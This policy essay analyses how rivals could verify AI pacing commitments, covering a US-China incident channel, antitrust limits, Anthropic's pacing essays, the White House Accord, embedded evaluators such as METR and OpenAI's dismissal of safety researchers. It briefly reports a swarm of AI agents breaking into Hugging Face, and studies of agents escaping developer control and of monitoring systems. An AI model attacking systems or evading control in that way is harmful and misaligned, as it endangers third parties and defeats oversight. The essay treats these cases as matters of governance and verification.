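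- In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling old missile launchers before the United States had raised the matter. It set a date for finishing and agreed not to begin sea trials of more replacement missile submarines until then.

The silos were a potential false alarm. If the United States had responded by building extra launchers, the Soviet Union would have seen an unprovoked breach. The late dismantling was a real breach, but the Soviet Union disclosed it and accepted a temporary restriction, much as a contrite player accepts punishment. Private meetings made both outcomes easier because neither government had to defend an accusation or a confession in public.

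The commission could not force either side to tell the truth, and its members discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar for years without agreement. It depended on satellites that each side had promised not to obstruct, so a delegation could often check the explanation it received. An AI commission would need an equivalent way to check explanations, such as the right to count chips at a disputed data centre within a fixed number of days. It could also settle definitions, for example whether reinforcement learning counts towards a training limit.

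### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to build a narrower arrangement. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks on AI. The two countries had held their last official AI dialogue in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). At that meeting, in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

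On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi approved the channel at their summit in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" and another round of talks by or in November. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese to "AI incidents" only because Trump prefers to call the technology "super intelligence". Neither passage defines an incident. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

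On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

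Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. These positions are compatible if the guardrails apply only to the two countries and require little of them. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

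Neither government has announced a limit on training that the other could verify, so the channel is a tool for explaining accidents, which could still be useful. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If such a swarm had attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American government operation. An early warning through the channel would have given Beijing another explanation.

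The American government would first have to learn of the incident from the lab. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the proposal lacked private-sector involvement and would do little to reduce competition. Chip controls, which the September proposal did not cover, remain a larger source of suspicion. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts warned that the new curbs could strain relations (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Disputes over chips were still unresolved after the leaders met (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

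### Whether anyone will answer

Earlier channels between the United States and China have often failed during crises. After an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, President George W. Bush tried twelve times to reach Jiang Zemin without success, according to a former official cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. China also did not answer American calls during an incident in March 2009 and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the military hotline is a procedure for requesting a call, and the 2008 agreement behind it gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond.

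A 48-hour delay would matter little for a question about a chip order, which an inspector might need weeks to answer, but it could be disastrous during a fast-moving cyberattack. Lawfare describes a possible AI emergency in which the two countries have only minutes to act together. The September channel is meant for incidents, so it needs to be faster than earlier hotlines were.

The record includes some apparent successes. In October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart and assured him that none was coming. Lawfare also cites public cases in which hotlines seem to have reduced tension. But most crisis communications are classified, and nobody can observe how a crisis would have gone without the call. Failures may also be easier to find than successes, since officials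 have more reason to complain about an unanswered call than to publicise one that calmed a rival.

### A pact without trust

Analysts disagree about whether the two countries need to trust each other first. Chen (2023) argues in *A Crisis in Communication* that only a foundation of trust will fix the problem of unanswered calls. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group similarly told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. Responding to the same worry, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said a notification system requires no strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable.

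In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes the strongest case for an agreement between distrustful rivals. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as rapid growth in AI's ability to do AI research without people. If the signs show danger outpacing safeguards, both would slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but says the agreement has to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that a government complies out of self-interest.

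An incident alert and a pause require different kinds of confidence. China can benefit from an American warning about a runaway AI agent even if it doubts American motives, as long as it can check some of the details. A state that pauses gives up progress, so it needs evidence that its rival has paused too. That evidence can replace trust, but how reliably violations must be detected depends on the penalty for them.

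Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the inspection example, but inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest state 5 percent of the time. Any state they accuse drops from its payoff under the agreement to 1 point and incurs a further penalty.

| Additional penalty | Share of violations inspectors must catch | Average loss to an honest state from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 53% | 0.1 |
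| 4 points | 29% | 0.3 |
| 16 points | 15% | 0.9 |

A heavier penalty lets weaker inspections deter cheating, as Wagman's argument implies, but it also makes each false alarm more harmful to an honest state. With the heaviest penalty in the table, false alarms would take away almost half of the 2 points that an honest state gains by joining the agreement. Letting the accused state challenge the evidence before the penalty takes effect would prevent some of that loss, if the inspectors can share what they found and the state has time to answer.

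## Verification between AI companies

An agreement between labs would have more parties than one between two states, and so more chances for one party to misread another. If six labs each watch the other five, they make 30 judgements a round instead of two. At a 5 percent error rate, the chance that a rival wrongly judges at least one honest lab to be cheating rises from about 10 percent with two parties to 79 percent with six. If all six labs relied on a single public report about each lab, the chance would be 26 percent.

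Retaliation is also harder to direct at a single lab. If a lab responds to one apparent breach by training a larger model, it puts pressure on the four labs nobody suspects as well as the one it means to punish.

Companies have some advantages over states in verifying each other's conduct. Staff move between labs and know how their former employers work, although confidentiality agreements limit what they can repeat. Customers use the products every day, though a release mostly shows what a lab was doing months earlier. The big American labs also answer to the same courts, which can enforce the contracts a lab has signed and hear suits from investors it has misled about safety.

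### What competition law allows

Those courts may also forbid the agreement the labs want. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among competitors to limit output is a standard example. The firms in Green and Porter's model, which hold back production and punish apparent cheats, form such a cartel. A court would refuse to enforce a pact like this and could penalise the labs for making it.

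Labs could reply that slowing down protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Regulators also have reason to distrust joint slowdowns. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

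In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggests how to structure safety talks without the exemption.

American law generally lets companies slow down separately, even if each is watching the others, as long as they have not agreed to do so. This leaves labs to bargain tacitly, which is when misreadings are hardest to correct. A lab that calls a rival to ask what a chip order is for may be creating evidence of a conspiracy. An outside evaluator who publishes findings about each lab reduces the need for such calls, although using an evaluator to police a secret pact would not make the pact legal.

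### What Anthropic promised in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models.
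2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and asked governments to require the same of other labs. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments. The essay also defined pacing loosely, as taking "adequate time" to align and safeguard models and having outside evaluators confirm it.

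Sam Altman replied that OpenAI agreed about pacing the frontier. He wrote "we will do the same" about giving evaluators employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), which interprets Anthropic's warnings as marketing. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called such agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

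Outsiders, including rivals, can find out whether OpenAI has embedded an evaluator, but not whether it has broken an agreement to "pace", because nobody has said what speed would break it.

### The November proposals

Amodei's sequel set out five principles for American legislation. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people) and provide for pacing the frontier. Amodei opposed weakening companies' legal liability and wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points but considered even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

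The essay described Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following these principles, which it hoped to formalise over time. By then Anthropic had let in its first embedded evaluators and disclosed the training delay. A rival can count both as evidence of restraint, but Anthropic had not promised to delay any later training run.

The speed limit would be especially hard to police. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the report's confidential version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

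METR also estimated a different quantity, how fast Anthropic's models were improving from all causes. Most of its team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A law that capped "acceleration" at two would have to specify which quantity it covered, and even then honest experts could disagree about whether Anthropic had passed the cap.

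Suppose the law caps improvement at twice the old pace, and an evaluator's estimates have a typical error of 20 percent. A lab improving at 1.8 times the old pace would appear to break the limit 29 percent of the time, and a lab improving at 2.4 times would appear to comply 20 percent of the time.

### The White House Accord

Between the two essays, on 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

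1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

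The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text creates no new regulatory requirements and leaves open whether governments should later turn the measures into law. Trump called the pact morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no mention of repercussions for companies that fail to comply. Companies appeared free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

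None of the four layers limits how fast a company improves its models, so a signatory could race at full speed and still comply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord would assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. Amodei welcomed it in his sequel for advocating steps like Anthropic's across the industry. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Until it is binding, a signature is weak evidence of a company's plans, because a company that meant to ignore the accord could sign it with little consequence.

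The president's signature also does not protect the companies' meetings from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval from federal officials gave them no immunity. The signatories face much less legal risk in agreeing on how to test models than in agreeing on how quickly to train them.

### What would break each promise

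The autumn's commitments differ in how easily a rival could tell that somebody had broken them.

| Commitment | Clear breach | Room for honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Ending their access, or replacing it with occasional visits | Which employee's access counts as "employee-like", and how much Anthropic may redact |
| OpenAI's promise to "do the same" | Refusing to embed any evaluator | When the promise falls due, and how long an evaluator must stay |
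| The labs' shared support for pacing | None until they set a limit | How much time is "adequate" |
| Anthropic's steps towards the five principles | Claiming to take a step that it has dropped | Which steps are promises and which are hopes |
| White House Accord | Having no outside auditor or no board committee | Who is independent, and what shows that controls work |

OpenAI's promise shows how such a disagreement could start. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One METR employee and one employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out the test. OpenAI could cite it as progress towards its promise. But a METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic for three weeks and published the results in March, six months before anybody promised embedded evaluators. So a competitor could reasonably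 say that a three-week visit is not what Altman agreed to.

### What an embedded evaluator can see and tell

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

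Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an evaluator embedded in an AI company can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and question employees directly. Rivals cannot learn these things from chip orders or releases. An embedded evaluator could tell a secret training run from growth in customer demand, unless the lab hid the run even from its own senior staff.

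METR's study of Anthropic's research speed gives an idea of the limits of verification. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed researchers and saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the models itself.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the evaluators may publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. After the heavy redactions in the research-speed study, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

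Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents could escape their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. A pacing agreement needs evidence about how fast a lab is improving, which is closer to the lab's trade secrets. Labs therefore face the same difficulty that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

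For now, rivals receive a shared signal, since they all read the same published conclusion, but they have to take the evidence behind it on trust. A single evaluator working inside several labs could confirm that each had kept to a common limit without revealing how any of them trains its models. But it would also hold several companies' secrets, which would make it a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

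### Who pays the evaluator

METR relies on donations, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies also give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

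An open letter in September asked for stricter terms than Anthropic has adopted. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than a hundred people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for:

- access equal to that of highly privileged employees
- direct communication with the company's board
- redactions only within a time limit and for a short list of reasons
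- protection from retaliation, including secure funding after an unflattering report
- no other significant business between the evaluator and the company

Accenture would struggle to meet the last condition. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its business clients, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

Some critics also doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts lab staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors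 who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the threat of serious government penalties backs those supervisors.

These objections weaken a clean report much more than a critical one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab is breaking a limit, and an independent evaluator would report a problem 80 percent of the time if there is one and 10 percent of the time if there is not. A clean report lowers the rival's estimate to 5 percent. If the rival also thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the evaluator would approve anything, a clean report lowers it only to 12 percent. A critical report raises it to 67 percent with or without that doubt, because only an independent evaluator would write one.

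A contract could answer part of Gyges's objection. Anthropic could give up its right to end METR's access early and agree to a financial penalty if it did so anyway. Competition law would not be an obstacle, because Anthropic and METR do not compete. However, contracts cannot fix weak tests. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about both the science and the independence of evaluation.

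### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

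A competitor could read the dismissals as ordinary enforcement of confidentiality, which any lab that admits outsiders will need, or as punishment for telling an evaluator too much. OpenAI and the researchers may both be sincere, if they disagreed about what the researchers' work with METR allowed them to share. METR's critical report on OpenAI's monitoring came out 13 days later, so OpenAI had not cut METR off altogether. But the report covered the system as it stood in July, so it is weak evidence of what staff would tell METR in October.

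In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even a misunderstanding could have that effect. Suppose ten employees know about a breach and each has a 20 percent chance of telling an embedded evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89 percent chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance of speaking up to 5 percent, the evaluator's chance falls to 40 percent. If the evaluator hears nothing, an observer who initially put the probability of a breach at 20 percent could lower it to 3 percent in the first case, but only to 13 percent in the second.

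The company's policies, its terms with METR and the messages would show which account is closer to the truth. Outsiders cannot see most of this, though a lawsuit could bring some of it out. Labs could prevent similar disputes by publishing rules, before an evaluator arrives, on what employees may disclose and through whom. An employee who followed those rules would have a defence, and rivals could judge a later dismissal against the published rules.
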